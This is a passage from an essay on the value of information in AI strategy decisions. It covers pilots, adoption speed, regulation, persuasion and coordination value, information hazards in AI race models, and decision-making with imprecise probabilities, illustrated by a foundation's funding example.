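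Suppose the foundation runs the briefings at a tenth of full size for a year and learns the sign for certain. If they harm, it loses 1.2 instead of 12. If they help, it expands them. Ignoring the cost of delay, the pilot is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 5.52

which is close to the 6 that free and immediate information would give. If even the smallest pilot revealed the sign, the foundation would want the smallest one possible.

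A smaller pilot usually reveals less. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of full adoption. A pilot at a tenth of full size would therefore detect a harmful programme only 10% of the time. Finding no harm would raise the foundation's credence from 0.6 to just 0.625, and the pilot's value would fall from 5.52 to about 1.63. That is only 0.43 more than the value of starting at full size, and the advantage would disappear if delay destroyed more than 8% of the benefit from the postponed part.

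In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model the chance that a limited release produces information as (μ/κ)^α, where μ is the number of users, κ is the number that guarantees information, and α is below 1. The first users therefore add the most to that chance. The model allows κ to be the whole population, so that only full release is certain to produce information. If α is then 0.5, releasing an AI system to 1% of people has a 10% chance of producing information, and releasing it to 25% has a 50% chance. Guerreiro and colleagues find that some testing is always worthwhile for a system too risky to release at once, provided the results might justify release. That conclusion depends on the first few users being this informative and on testing having no fixed cost.

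A pilot can also mispredict the effect at full scale, however many people take part. The foundation would probably use its best briefers first and send them to the friendliest legislators. Opponents of AI regulation might ignore ten briefings but organise against a hundred. Suppose half of the harmful cases show up only at full scale. The probability of a favourable pilot result would then be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and such a result would raise the credence that the briefings help only to 0.75. If the foundation expanded the programme after a favourable result, the harm that the pilot missed would lower the plan's expected value by 0.2 × 12 = 2.4.

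A trial can also make a helpful intervention look harmful. Gans points out that generative AI in schools may first make students harder to assess and less motivated, and later give them new, personalised ways to learn. A school that ran only a short trial could therefore reject something that would have helped. A longer trial might correct that error, but a larger one of the same length might not. A foundation worried about scaling up a harmful programme could include average briefers and some hostile legislators in its pilot, to cover the conditions in which harm is most likely.

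Health policy has a formal version of the pilot. In England, NICE can recommend a treatment "only in research", so patients can get it only by joining a study. Alternatively, it can approve the treatment with research, so doctors can prescribe it while a study continues. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) developed a framework for choosing between the two. Two of its main questions are whether the research would still be possible after approval and whether approval would commit money that the health service could not recover.

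NICE might restrict a treatment that it expects to be good value because approving it can prevent the research that would check whether it is. Patients have little reason to join a trial that may give them the old treatment if any doctor can prescribe the new one. Similarly, if the foundation briefs every legislator, it will have no unbriefed legislators to compare them with.

The restriction denies patients outside the study a treatment that probably works. If the research can continue after approval and the health service can easily reverse the decision, approval with research looks better. This matches the running example, where the largest loss from delay that would still justify waiting fell from 80% to 20% once it was possible to stop early. The analogy is weaker on enforcement, because NICE's recommendations govern what a whole health service offers, while a foundation that limits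 its own programme to a pilot cannot stop another funder from going straight to full scale.

### Should learning slow AI adoption?

Several economists have applied the same reasoning to how fast society should adopt AI. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different sources of new information.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt a transformative technology gradually. In their model, the new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some of the industries using the new technology cannot switch back. Society learns about the risk only as time passes, and lowers its estimate of the risk with each year that passes without a disaster.

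In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% probability of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40 years, which is roughly how long full adoption takes. After a disaster, half of the industries using the technology would be stuck with it, so an industry that adopts at the start has about a 0.5% chance a year of getting stuck. In the industries with the mildest damages, getting stuck wipes out all future output, which is worth 50 years of current output at the example's growth and interest rates. To justify that risk, the new technology would have to raise output by 0.5% × 50 = 25% at the start.

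In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption takes almost 60 years if the new technology's growth rate is 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%. Faster growth slows adoption partly because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses little of the total. The 60-year figure is fragile because 3.8% is just below the model's 4% discount rate, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that adoption falls to zero as the two rates meet.

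Gans challenges the assumption that learning comes from time alone. If people discover AI's harms only by using it, delay postpones the discovery as well as the benefits. Suppose the foundation's briefings are worth +10 or −12 in each of two years, with the second year discounted by 10%. Without learning, the foundation should start only if its credence that they help is above 0.545. If a full year of briefings reveals the sign and the foundation can then stop, starting is worth 10 + 9 = 19 in the good case and −12 in the bad case. The threshold falls to 12/31, or about 0.39, so the foundation might still be right to start the briefings even if it thinks they will probably do harm.

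If the foundation cannot scale back what it starts, learning pulls optimists and pessimists towards the middle. At a credence of 0.6, the foundation should start at about 64% of full size, instead of 100% without learning. At 0.53, where it would otherwise have declined, it should start at about 47%. (These figures use Gans's payoffs directly, because the thresholds printed in the 2024 manuscript do not all follow from them.) Gans compares first-period adoption with and without learning:

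| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists; faster or unchanged for pessimists |
| From tests or time alone | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Optimists here are people who would adopt AI on their present beliefs. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay belongs in the bottom right of the table. They had listed learning through early adoption as a question for future work, so the two papers disagree less about the theory than about which assumption fits AI. The right assumption probably varies by harm. Before releasing a model, a laboratory can test whether it will help someone make a weapon, but it can't observe how a million students will change their study habits.

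Guerreiro and colleagues ask what a regulator should do when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. The standard economic remedy is to make developers pay for the harm they cause, but it fails here because optimists expect to pay little. Under the two-stage rule that Guerreiro and colleagues propose instead, the regulator first either permits release or requires a test on a limited group of users, and then uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a case where a developer chose a limited release voluntarily. Their benchmark assumes withdrawing a system ends its harm, which may be false if someone has already copied it.

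*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both from using a technology and from the passage of time, since some side effects appear only later. It recommends a speed limit, a cap on how far a developer may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The paper proves that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result across the ways the developer might learn. The proof assumes that the developer knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is. So if the developer chooses to go slower than the limit, it must have seen a good reason for caution, and society would want it to slow down too.

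Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models was premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have taught people a great deal and have not caused significant harm. This is evidence that learning from use was valuable, but weaker evidence about whether a pause was a bad bet at the time. In the running example, the briefings turn out to help 60% of the time. In those cases, a foundation that had waited would look too cautious, even if waiting had the higher expected value.

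Many supporters of a pause hope that researchers will use the time to make AI safer. Quasi-option value doesn't include this benefit, because it counts only the value of waiting for new information. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this case. A regulator wants to promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit of 12 months on the delay to AI development, but doesn't know how productive safety research is.

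Gan's scenario takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project. Development at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, for a total of 17.2 months. The regulator can allow at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can bring the danger under the cap within that limit.

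One policy that works at 0.69 times the assumed productivity is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then resume development. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company can follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

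This gives research on the productivity of safety work a clear decision threshold. Evidence that raised the regulator's lowest plausible estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 would make it possible to keep both promises, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would only make them easier to keep. The regulator needs only a lower bound, so it doesn't have to settle on a single probability or on a credal set (a set of probability functions used for a belief too vague for one number).

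A small pilot would be a poor way to learn about the danger itself in this scenario. Three quarters of the risk comes after the halfway point in capability, which the company passes about three months before the end, so a year of safe operation with weaker systems would provide little evidence about the strongest ones. Gan also assumes that the company obeys the rules, and models rival developers only through the 12-month limit.

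## Research meant to persuade or coordinate other people

The calculations so far have covered decision value, which is the value of research to a decision-maker who learns from it. People also pay for AI strategy research for its persuasion value, which is what a researcher or sponsor gains by moving other people's choices toward a view they already hold themselves. For example, a think tank that has long favoured a pause in AI development might commission a study of pauses to win over legislators. Research can also have coordination value, which comes from getting several parties to act on the same plan.

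A report can have any one of these kinds of value without the other two. For example, a confidential memo that leads one funder to cancel a grant has only decision value.

### Two funders and two plans

In an example of pure coordination value, two foundations must each back either a treaty campaign or a licensing campaign. The plans are equally good, but neither works with half the money. The gain is 10 if both foundations back the same plan and 0 if they split. Each chooses at random, so they match half the time and the expected gain is 5.

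Then a report comes out that presents the treaty as the leading plan. It contains no new evidence, and the only belief it changes is that each foundation now expects the other to back the treaty. Both therefore back it, and the gain is 10. The coordination value is 5. Perfect information about which plan is better would have been worth nothing, because the two plans are equally good.

Readership matters more here than for decision value. Suppose each foundation reads the report with probability *r* and otherwise picks at random. The report is then worth 5*r*², because it helps only if both read it. Doubling *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore quadruples the value, from 0.45 to 1.8. If a rival report singles out licensing and each foundation is equally likely to follow either report, the expected gain falls back to 5, its level with no report.

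The foundations might also have settled the matter with a phone call, in which case the report saved them only that call. A reader with scenario-planning experience made a similar point in reply to Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, which proposes AI tools for forecasting and planning. The reader argued that the main value of a scenario exercise often comes from getting the relevant people into a room, and that automating the exercise could lose that value.

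Coordination can also do harm. Suppose instead that each plan needs only one funder, and that exactly one of the two will work, though nobody knows which. The foundations are certain to gain 10 if they split, and can expect 5 if they back the same plan or 7.5 if each chooses at random. A report that draws both to the treaty therefore has a coordination value of −2.5. Much of AI safety may be more like this case, since nobody knows which research approach will succeed. Economists have studied a related problem since 2002, when Morris and Shin showed that public information can make people worse off if private and social incentives diverge (recounted in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, 2025). People who want to match one another rely too heavily on information everyone has seen, so they all share its errors.

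In both examples the foundations want the same thing, while companies and governments competing over AI often don't. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that good outcomes in its AI race games almost always required coordination between parties with strong incentives to compete. A report that names a plan won't be enough to coordinate parties if each would rather defect from it.

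### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether someone can profit from persuading a perfectly rational person who knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

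The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the guilty 30% after a perfect one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates a defendant with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of those it incriminates are guilty. The judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting at a 50% probability of guilt, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

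The judge gets nothing out of this. Acquitting everyone gives the right verdict 70% of the time. After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge correctly convicts the guilty 30% and correctly acquits 40%, which is also 70%. The table adds a case from a textbook, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), in which three quarters of those incriminated are guilty:

| Investigation | Defendants convicted | Verdicts that are right |
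|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Perfect | 30% | 100% |
| Incriminates 1 in 7 of the innocent | 40% | 90% |
| Incriminates 3 in 7 of the innocent | 60% | 70% |

The same trick works on a foundation. Suppose a foundation has a credence of 0.4 that the briefings for legislators help, so it would decline to fund them. A sponsor who wants them funded designs a study that always comes out favourable if the briefings help, and comes out favourable five times in nine if they harm. A favourable result then has a probability of about 0.73 and raises the foundation's credence to exactly its decision threshold, 12/22. The foundation funds the briefings about 73% of the time, but its expected value is still 0.4 × 10 − 0.333 × 12 = 0. A perfect study would have raised that value to 4, but would have won the sponsor the grant only 40% of the time.

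This depends on the decision being all or nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who funds a study for a politician choosing a policy on a continuous scale. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed target. The lobbyist should commission a study that reveals everything if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less than half. A slanted study is never the best choice. They suggest that where industries do pay for biased studies, the audience may not be fully rational, or the lobbyists may be able to distort the results afterwards.

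The judge also has to know how the prosecutor's method works. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) shows that if the judge can assess the method only from a limited sample of results, slight uncertainty forces the prosecutor to reveal more, and the judge is better off. A foundation could get a similar benefit by telling sponsors that it will check their methods and discount anything it can't verify.

### When shared information does harm

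Good's theorem still applies to the judge, who neither gains nor loses from the investigation. It stops applying when several people learn and then respond to one another.

Suppose one farmer's field produces 100 sacks of grain in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, another farmer's does the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally likely. If they agree before the season to share whatever grows, each can count on 50 sacks. But if a perfect forecast comes out before they make the agreement, the farmer who is about to harvest 100 sacks will refuse to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore has an equal chance of ending up with 100 sacks or none. The average is still 50, but anyone who dislikes risk is worse off. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) concluded more generally that a community of such people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep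 quiet until they had finished trading.

Good's proof assumes that the person choosing can still act as if they hadn't seen the evidence. The farmers can't, because sharing requires both of them to agree and both have heard the forecast. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives general conditions under which taking information away from every player makes all of them better off.

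Hirshleifer also found the opposite problem, that private information can be very profitable to one person but worthless to the group as a whole. A trader who alone knows next year's harvest can sell claims that will pay nothing and buy the ones that will pay. If nobody changes what they plant, the gain comes entirely from other traders.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

In AI strategy, information about who is ahead is the most likely to do this kind of harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everyone.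 A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the best strategies are:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses full safety. A team in this position can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add danger to a race it was going to win anyway.
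- If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number. Weak teams take the risks.
- If every team knows every capability, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, or at 1 if the lead is more than 1. The danger comes from close races.

Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the weaker team's capability is 0.3 instead, publication removes the danger altogether, because the leader can be fully safe and still win. Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

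| Setting (two teams) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both settings, but AI companies can hardly forget what they know about their own systems. The practical question is therefore whether to move from the middle column to the last one, for instance by publishing a careful comparison of the leading laboratories. This move raises the danger in the first setting and lowers it in the second.

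*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, a state's chance of winning rises with its lead at a rate set by *m*, called decisiveness. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 86% chance if *m* is 6. Public information about capabilities is safer than private information in this model unless decisiveness is high. In the plotted case, with an enmity of 0.9, private information becomes safer at *m* = 6. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners helps little even in a close race, so the benefit of discovering that a race is lopsided outweighs the harm of discovering that it is close.

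Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with history. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force came to believe that it was far behind. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Accurate public figures might have prevented the American rush to build missiles. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the two sides were close, and it set off the space race. These cases are only weak evidence for the model because they were chosen to illustrate it.

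Strategy research could raise decisiveness. In 1939–40, when physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Once the estimates had narrowed, the US could forecast the remaining time to a bomb and greatly increased its spending. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence might similarly encourage a confident leader to race. A better forecast could therefore have high decision value for a foundation but do harm once governments read it.

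Even a true warning can lead a rival to speed up. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability. If it publishes, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. In Ding's numerical example, warnings slightly reduce the chance of an accident, even though the rival speeds up after 61% of them. A larger reward for publishing nearly doubles the number of warnings, but the rival then speeds up after every one, and accidents become more likely than if nobody had warned. If the reward stays at its original level and the laboratory can also warn defenders confidentially, the rival speeds up after only 8% of warnings, and the reduction in risk is more than six times as large.

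Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Mythos model changed OpenAI's release schedule. But OpenAI has reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, so rivals do react to news of progress. (Ding also proves that warnings always reduce risk when the laboratory's only reward for giving them is fewer accidents. The trouble starts with outside rewards such as publicity and subsidies.)

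### Telling the values apart

A report's value to its sponsor and to outside readers depends mostly on whether its authors would have published the opposite finding and whether the sponsor would have acted on it. If a think tank campaigning for a pause would have shelved an unfavourable study and kept campaigning, the study has only persuasion value for the think tank. A funder who would have dropped a grant after bad news, without publishing, gets decision value from the research, but outsiders should read the published version as advocacy. If the sponsor would have published bad news and ignored it, readers can still learn from the report, though it won't change what the sponsor does.

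The test for coordination value is instead whether a reader would gain anything if nobody else read the report. In the example of the two foundations, the reader would gain nothing.

Sponsors will naturally say that they would have published any result, so their publication record is better evidence than this assurance, and a commitment made in advance is better still. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its authors registered it publicly before enrolling any patients. Before starting work, a strategy researcher could similarly post the question, the method and the finding that would change the recommendation.

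People who estimate the worth of a report sometimes add its effects on different parties together, which can count one benefit several times. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.9 that the briefings help, and offers the sceptical foundation the study that is right 80% of the time. A favourable finding would raise the foundation's credence from 0.4 to 0.73, and it would fund the briefings. By the foundation's own credence, the study is worth

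0.32 × 10 − 0.12 × 12 = 1.76

and by the researcher's, it is worth

0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 12 = 6.96

The two figures are rival estimates of the study's effect on a single grant, so the first can't be counted as decision value and added to the second as persuasion value. Their sum, 8.72, is higher than even the 8 that the study would be worth to somebody certain that the briefings help. Anyone modelling research that works by influencing funders has to pick one set of credences, calculate the expected result with and without the report, and subtract once.

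Coordination value can be double-counted in the same way. Each of the two foundations could truthfully say that the report raised the expected gain by 5, but adding their figures would give 10, when the total rise was only 5.

In Hirshleifer's version of the problem, a horse race costs $100 to run and is worth $5 to society because it identifies the faster horse. Each owner is sure their horse is faster and expects to win $90 in bets. No owner would pay for the race alone, but two would split the cost because together they expect to win $180. Two camps in AI strategy could similarly fund a study together, each confident that the result will persuade the other.

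### The case for persuasive research

The gap between 1.76 and 6.96 is also the best argument for research meant to persuade. If the researcher is right about the briefings, the foundation's estimate badly understates what the study would achieve. People who have thought about a problem for years may already know what they would do, but somebody else controls the money. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study this kind of situation, in which the two sides start from different beliefs and one influences the other by choosing a public experiment. The persuasion needn't harm the foundation. The 80% study is worth something by either side's credence, unlike the study that the sponsor designed to land exactly on the threshold.

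Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker who works on AI, has argued that research needs to be long and thorough to persuade or coordinate people. He thinks a lack of strategic clarity is the main obstacle to reducing existential risk from AI, and he recommends "worldview investigations", reports that give a best-guess numerical answer to a big question, such as when transformative AI will arrive. In his view, one-off papers of under 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding, because they can't be thorough enough to persuade or solid enough for later work to build on. He learns more from projects that take one to five years of full-time work. His example is Saif Khan's series on semiconductor supply chains and policy, which he found convincing as strategy only around the eighth paper, about two years in.

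One critic objected that this amounts to saying more research is better than less, and that Khan's series consisted of shorter pieces that other people could criticise along the way. Muehlhauser replied that short pieces add up when one author or team carries the context from each to the next, but that different authors almost never manage this. The page count seems a loose guide, since a report on power-seeking AI that he lists as a model comes to about 90 pages by his own conversion of 300 words to a page. It is easier to accept his other advice, which is to attack the big question directly, share rough drafts early, and state how confident the author is in each claim and why.

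Thoroughness makes a report's conclusion more likely to be adopted, whether or not it is correct. Few readers can check several hundred pages, and some will defer to the report because of the effort behind it. A foundation that doubts it would notice the flaws in an impressive report may have good reason not to read it. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that someone who is unsure they will update correctly can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant evidence.

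The greater worry is that the wish to persuade can distort the findings, even if nobody lies. Suppose a sponsor repeats the 80% study up to five times, stops at the first favourable result and publishes only that one. If the errors are independent and the briefings harm, the sponsor still gets a favourable result 67% of the time. The sceptical foundation, believing this is the only study, raises its credence to 0.73 and pays. Had it known about the repeats, it would have raised its credence only to about 0.50 and declined. On average the foundation loses 0.84, whereas it would have lost nothing by ignoring the sponsor.

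Researchers can produce the same effect without running anything twice, by choosing which considerations to model and stopping when the answer looks right. The researcher's credence of 0.9 may rest on earlier reports written this way by people who already agreed with each other, and if so, the 6.96 is inflated too. Such selective modeling is harder when opponents agree on the questions beforehand, as the participants in an adversarial collaboration on AI risk did.

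## Value of information without precise probabilities

Every calculation so far has needed an exact credence that the briefings help, such as 0.6 or 0.4. Suppose the foundation's staff can't justify one. They have read the arguments on both sides and can rule out anything below 0.3 or above 0.7, but have no reason to favor any particular number in between.

Decision theorists represent such a belief with a set of probability functions, called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee, where each function is one member's opinion and the whole committee represents what one person believes. When evidence arrives, each member updates in the ordinary way, and the updated opinions make up the new set.

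A credal set from 0.3 to 0.7 differs from both a credence of 0.5 and exact indifference. Someone indifferent between funding the briefings and declining would fund them if they became even slightly better. Under the credal set, the value of funding ranges from −5.4 to 3.4. Improving the programme by 0.1 would shift the range to −5.3 to 3.5 and leave the staff as undecided as before.

### Why someone might hold a credal set about AI

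Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There are no statistics on such bags and no obvious symmetries to reason from, so a 54% probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems no better supported than 18% or 91%. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact credence anyway, but the example shows why many philosophers disagree. They think the evidence itself doesn't support any one number, so a faster computer or better introspection wouldn't help.

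Many questions in AI strategy are like the bag. No earlier technology closely resembles advanced AI, and the arguments about it differ greatly in kind. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness about the consequences of an act. In simple cases, the unforeseeable effects are symmetrical. Sending a grant letter on Monday could, through some chain of accidents, change who wins an election in fifty years, but so could sending it on Tuesday, so it seems reasonable to let the two possibilities cancel out.

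In complex cases there are systematic reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, legislators who understand AI may write better laws, but they may also conclude that their country has to build it first. These effects aren't symmetrical, so they need not cancel, and a funder who gives them equal weight is guessing. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. If so, even the date of the letter can't be treated as a simple case.

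A credal set can also represent the different credences of a committee's members. If one trustee of a foundation has a credence of 0.3 and another has 0.7, the foundation has no single credence, even though each trustee does.

### Three decision rules

With a credal set, each option has many expected values, and theorists disagree about what to do with them. Three of the main rules are:

- **Maximin expected value.** Find the lowest expected value that any member of the set gives to each option, and choose the option for which this figure is highest.
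- **E-admissibility.** An option is permissible if at least one member ranks it first (ties count). The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed this rule.
- **Maximality.** An option is permissible unless every member agrees that some other option is better.

Under the first rule, the foundation should decline, because funding could be worth −5.4 and declining is always worth 0. Under the other two, it may either fund or decline. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) notes that E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options.

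Maximality and E-admissibility can permit different choices when there are three options. Suppose the foundation could also run the briefings at half size, with a fixed cost of 0.5, for a net payoff of +4.5 if they help and −6.5 if they harm. A member with a credence of 0.3 thinks this is better than full funding, and a member with a credence of 0.7 thinks it is better than declining. Maximality therefore permits it. But no member ranks it first, so it isn't E-admissible. E-admissibility seems the more sensible rule here, since no committee member would choose the half-size programme if the decision were theirs alone.

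### What a study is worth to an undecided foundation

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is between 3 and about 5.45 across the set of credences. Below the decision threshold of 0.545, the foundation would decline, and the EVPI is 10 times its credence, rising from 3 at a credence of 0.3 to about 5.45 at the threshold. Above the threshold, it would fund, and the EVPI is 12 times the chance of harm, falling from about 5.45 to 3.6 at a credence of 0.7. The foundation therefore doesn't need to settle on a credence to know that a perfect study costing less than 3 is worth buying.

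Fallible studies are harder to justify. The table shows the credal set after each finding:

| Accuracy of the study | After a favourable finding | After an unfavourable finding | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.22 to 0.61 | Nothing |
| 70% | 0.50 to 0.84 | 0.16 to 0.50 | Only an unfavourable finding settles the choice |
| 80% | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.37 | Either finding settles the choice |

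A study that is right 60% of the time leaves committee members on both sides of the threshold whatever the result, while one that is right 80% of the time moves them all to the same side. An unfavourable result is enough to bring all members to the same side if the study is right more than about 66% of the time. A favourable result does so only above about 74%, because the most sceptical member starts further from the threshold than the most optimistic one.

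The 80% study has an EVSI of 0.72 for the member at 0.3, about 3.27 for a member at the threshold, and 1.48 for the member at 0.7, so all of them would accept any price below 0.72.

The 60% study contains some useful information. A person with a precise credence between about 0.44 and 0.64 would act on its finding, and at the threshold the study would be worth 1.09. But the committee would still be split after the study, so a member who thinks the finding should decide the matter can't count on the others to agree. On the maximin rule, the foundation would decline after either finding, so the study would be worth nothing.

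### Evidence that widens a belief

In these examples the evidence moved the committee in one direction, but evidence can also spread the members out. This is called dilation when a precise or nearly precise belief becomes imprecise whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Molinari uses a coin puzzle devised by the philosopher Roger White. You know a coin is fair but know nothing about some claim A, so your credal set for A runs from just above 0 to just below 1. Jack, who knows whether A is true, paints over the coin so you can't tell heads from tails. If A is true, he writes "A" on the heads side and "not A" on the tails side, and if A is false, he does the reverse. Then he tosses the coin.

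Before you see the result, your credence in heads is exactly 0.5. If the side marked "A" lands face up, the coin has landed heads if A is true and tails if A is false, so your credence in heads must equal your credence in A, which is anywhere from 0 to 1. If "not A" lands face up, your credence in heads must equal your credence that A is false, which is just as vague. You can therefore predict before the toss that looking at the coin will make your precise credence in heads almost completely uninformative.

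A bet that gains $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails has an expected value of $5 before looking. After looking, its expected value ranges from −$90 to $100, so someone who follows the maximin rule will turn it down. That person would therefore pay up to $5 not to look.

The same thing can happen to the foundation. Suppose a fair lottery will decide which of two teams, X or Y, runs the briefings. The teams' pooled records show that briefings help 60% of the time when each team does the same number, but nobody knows each team's own success rate. X might help 90% of the time and Y 30%, or the reverse, or anything in between. Before the lottery, the credence that the programme helps is exactly 0.6, and funding is worth 1.2. Once the foundation learns which team has won, the credence becomes a range from 0.3 to 0.9, whichever team it is. Under the maximin rule, the foundation then declines to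 fund the programme, so it would pay up to 1.2 to avoid learning which team won.

The example of the teams is adapted from one in Bradley and Steele that uses two urns of marbles. They credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008), among others, with showing earlier that someone whose uncertainty takes the form of a set of probabilities may pay to avoid free evidence. In *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2004) likewise argue that such people are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what they are predicting.

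Good's theorem, which shows that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, holds for each member separately. A member who thinks X succeeds 90% of the time would like to know the winner, fund X and turn down Y, and values that plan at 3.9 instead of 1.2. The member who thinks the opposite also wants to know the winner, for the opposite reason. Bradley and Steele point out that this agreement doesn't show that the committee should get the information, because each member wants it on the assumption that they will decide what to do with it, and none of them will. If they all know that the committee resolves disagreements by looking at the worst case, they also all know that the programme will go unfunded.

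### Permitting ignorance without requiring it

Bradley and Steele see three claims that can't all be true:

1. Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
2. A rational person can have imprecise beliefs.
3. Every plausible decision rule for imprecise beliefs sometimes allows paying to avoid free evidence.

They keep the second and third and weaken the first. They argue that a good rule may sometimes permit people to avoid free evidence but should never require it. The maximin rule fails this test, while maximality and E-admissibility pass it.

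The proof for maximality is short. After each possible finding, any given committee member's favourite option is permissible, because no option can be better in everyone's eyes than one that somebody ranks first. So the foundation might pick that member's favourite whatever it learns. By Good's theorem, the member thinks this would be at least as good as choosing now. The member therefore can't be sure that learning is worse, and neither can the committee.

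In the example of the two teams, the member who thinks X succeeds 90% of the time sees four possibilities. After learning the winner, the foundation might fund only X (worth 3.9), fund either team (1.2), fund neither (0) or fund only Y (−2.7). Funding without learning the winner is worth 1.2, which falls inside this range. The member therefore can't say whether it is better to learn the winner first or to fund without learning it, and both are permissible.

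Bradley and Steele think every alternative rule would also sometimes permit paying to avoid information, because any theory that allows imprecise beliefs has to give up one of two principles behind the standard theory. One is that a person can rank all their options. The other, called independence, is that if A is better than B, then a lottery between A and C is better than the same lottery with B in place of A. Maximality gives up the complete ranking, while the maximin rule keeps it and gives up independence. But someone who prefers A to B, yet prefers the lottery with B in it, will want to avoid learning how the lottery came out, because they know they would then switch to A.

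This is a respectable defence of imprecise beliefs, but it is not much help to a programme officer, because a rule that always permits buying a study and often permits refusing it gives no figure to compare with the study's cost. The 80% study, however, settles the choice, so its value is at least 0.72 under every member of the credal set. A foundation with a wide credal set should probably look for studies that are decisive in this way and be wary of the rest.

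### Ways to keep evidence valuable

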